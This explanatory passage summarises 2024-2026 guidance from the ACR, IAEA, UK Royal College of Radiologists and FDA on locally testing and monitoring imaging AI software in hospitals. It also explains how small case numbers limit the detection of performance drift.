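The most specific recommendations for hospitals are in the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the college approved in 2026. In the version that went to its council in May, the college recommends that physicians evaluate new software on local data before wider use, with images from a variety of scanner makers, models and protocols. The practice should agree beforehand on what performance is acceptable, and afterward keep monitoring accuracy, calibration, drift (a gradual decline in performance) and results in patient subgroups. The college gives no minimum number of cases, and its recommendations are not a legal standard.

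Imaging practices that follow such procedures can earn the college's ARCH-AI quality designation. According to AHRA, an association for imaging managers, the designation recognises organisations that attest to having acceptance testing and monitoring in place. It therefore doesn't prove that a particular model did well in a local test.

In *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly tells hospitals to introduce AI with the same rigour as a new CT or MRI scanner. The UK Royal College of Radiologists' *AI Deployment Fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) recommends planning for local evidence and performance monitoring.

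The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals mainly with manufacturers. In January 2025 it published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

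The FDA asked in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) how manufacturers, hospitals and others measure performance in everyday use, including how they detect changes in a model's inputs and outputs. A hospital can detect such changes without labels, but they don't show how accurate the model is. The FDA said the request was for discussion only and was not guidance.

Neither the American College of Radiology, in its recommendations, nor the FDA, in its request, accepts a label-free accuracy estimate in place of a local test. The college also advises monitoring accuracy and calibration, which implies that hospitals will still need some labels after they start using the model.

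Sample size limits monitoring just as it limits the first test. If a detector's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, a confidence interval based on 50 new cancers would exclude 90% only slightly more than half the time, and a small hospital might need years to collect that many cases. The college also recommends comparing results through shared registries, which could reveal a problem sooner if other hospitals use the same software on similar scanners.
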